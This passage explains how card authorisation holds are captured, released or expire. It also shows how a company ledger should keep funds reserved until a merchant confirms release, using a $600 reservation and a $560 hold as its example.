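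If the merchant cancels the order, it should release the hold. If it neither captures the payment nor releases the hold, the hold expires, often after about a week for online purchases. The period depends on the card network, the bank and the type of business.

A hold is similar to a reservation in the company's ledger, except that the merchant and the bank decide when it ends. Suppose A has reserved $600 and Northfield places a $560 hold:

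| What happens to the hold | What the ledger should do |
|---|---|
| Northfield captures $560 | Record $560 as spent and free the other $40 |
| Northfield confirms that it has released the hold | Free the $600 |
| The hold expires, but Northfield hasn't cancelled the order | Keep the $600 reserved and ask Northfield whether it still intends to charge |

The last row matters because a merchant may try to capture the payment late. Some payment providers refuse and require a new approval from the bank, which may decline. In other cases the late charge can still reach the card account after the bank has made the credit available again. If the ledger had already freed the $600, that charge could take the company over its cap.

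A payment token's expiry doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Stripe's library, the expiry is the last time a merchant can use the token to confirm a payment, and the maximum is the most the merchant can capture. Northfield might confirm the payment on Monday, before the token expires, and capture it on Thursday. On Tuesday, the token's record of captured payments would presumably still show $0, although $560 was on hold. A company that used the captured total as its record of spending would let B spend the same money.

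Revoking the token on Tuesday might also be too late, because Northfield already has the bank's approval. The manager would have to cancel the order with Northfield and get confirmation that it had released the hold. Until then, the ledger should keep A's money reserved.
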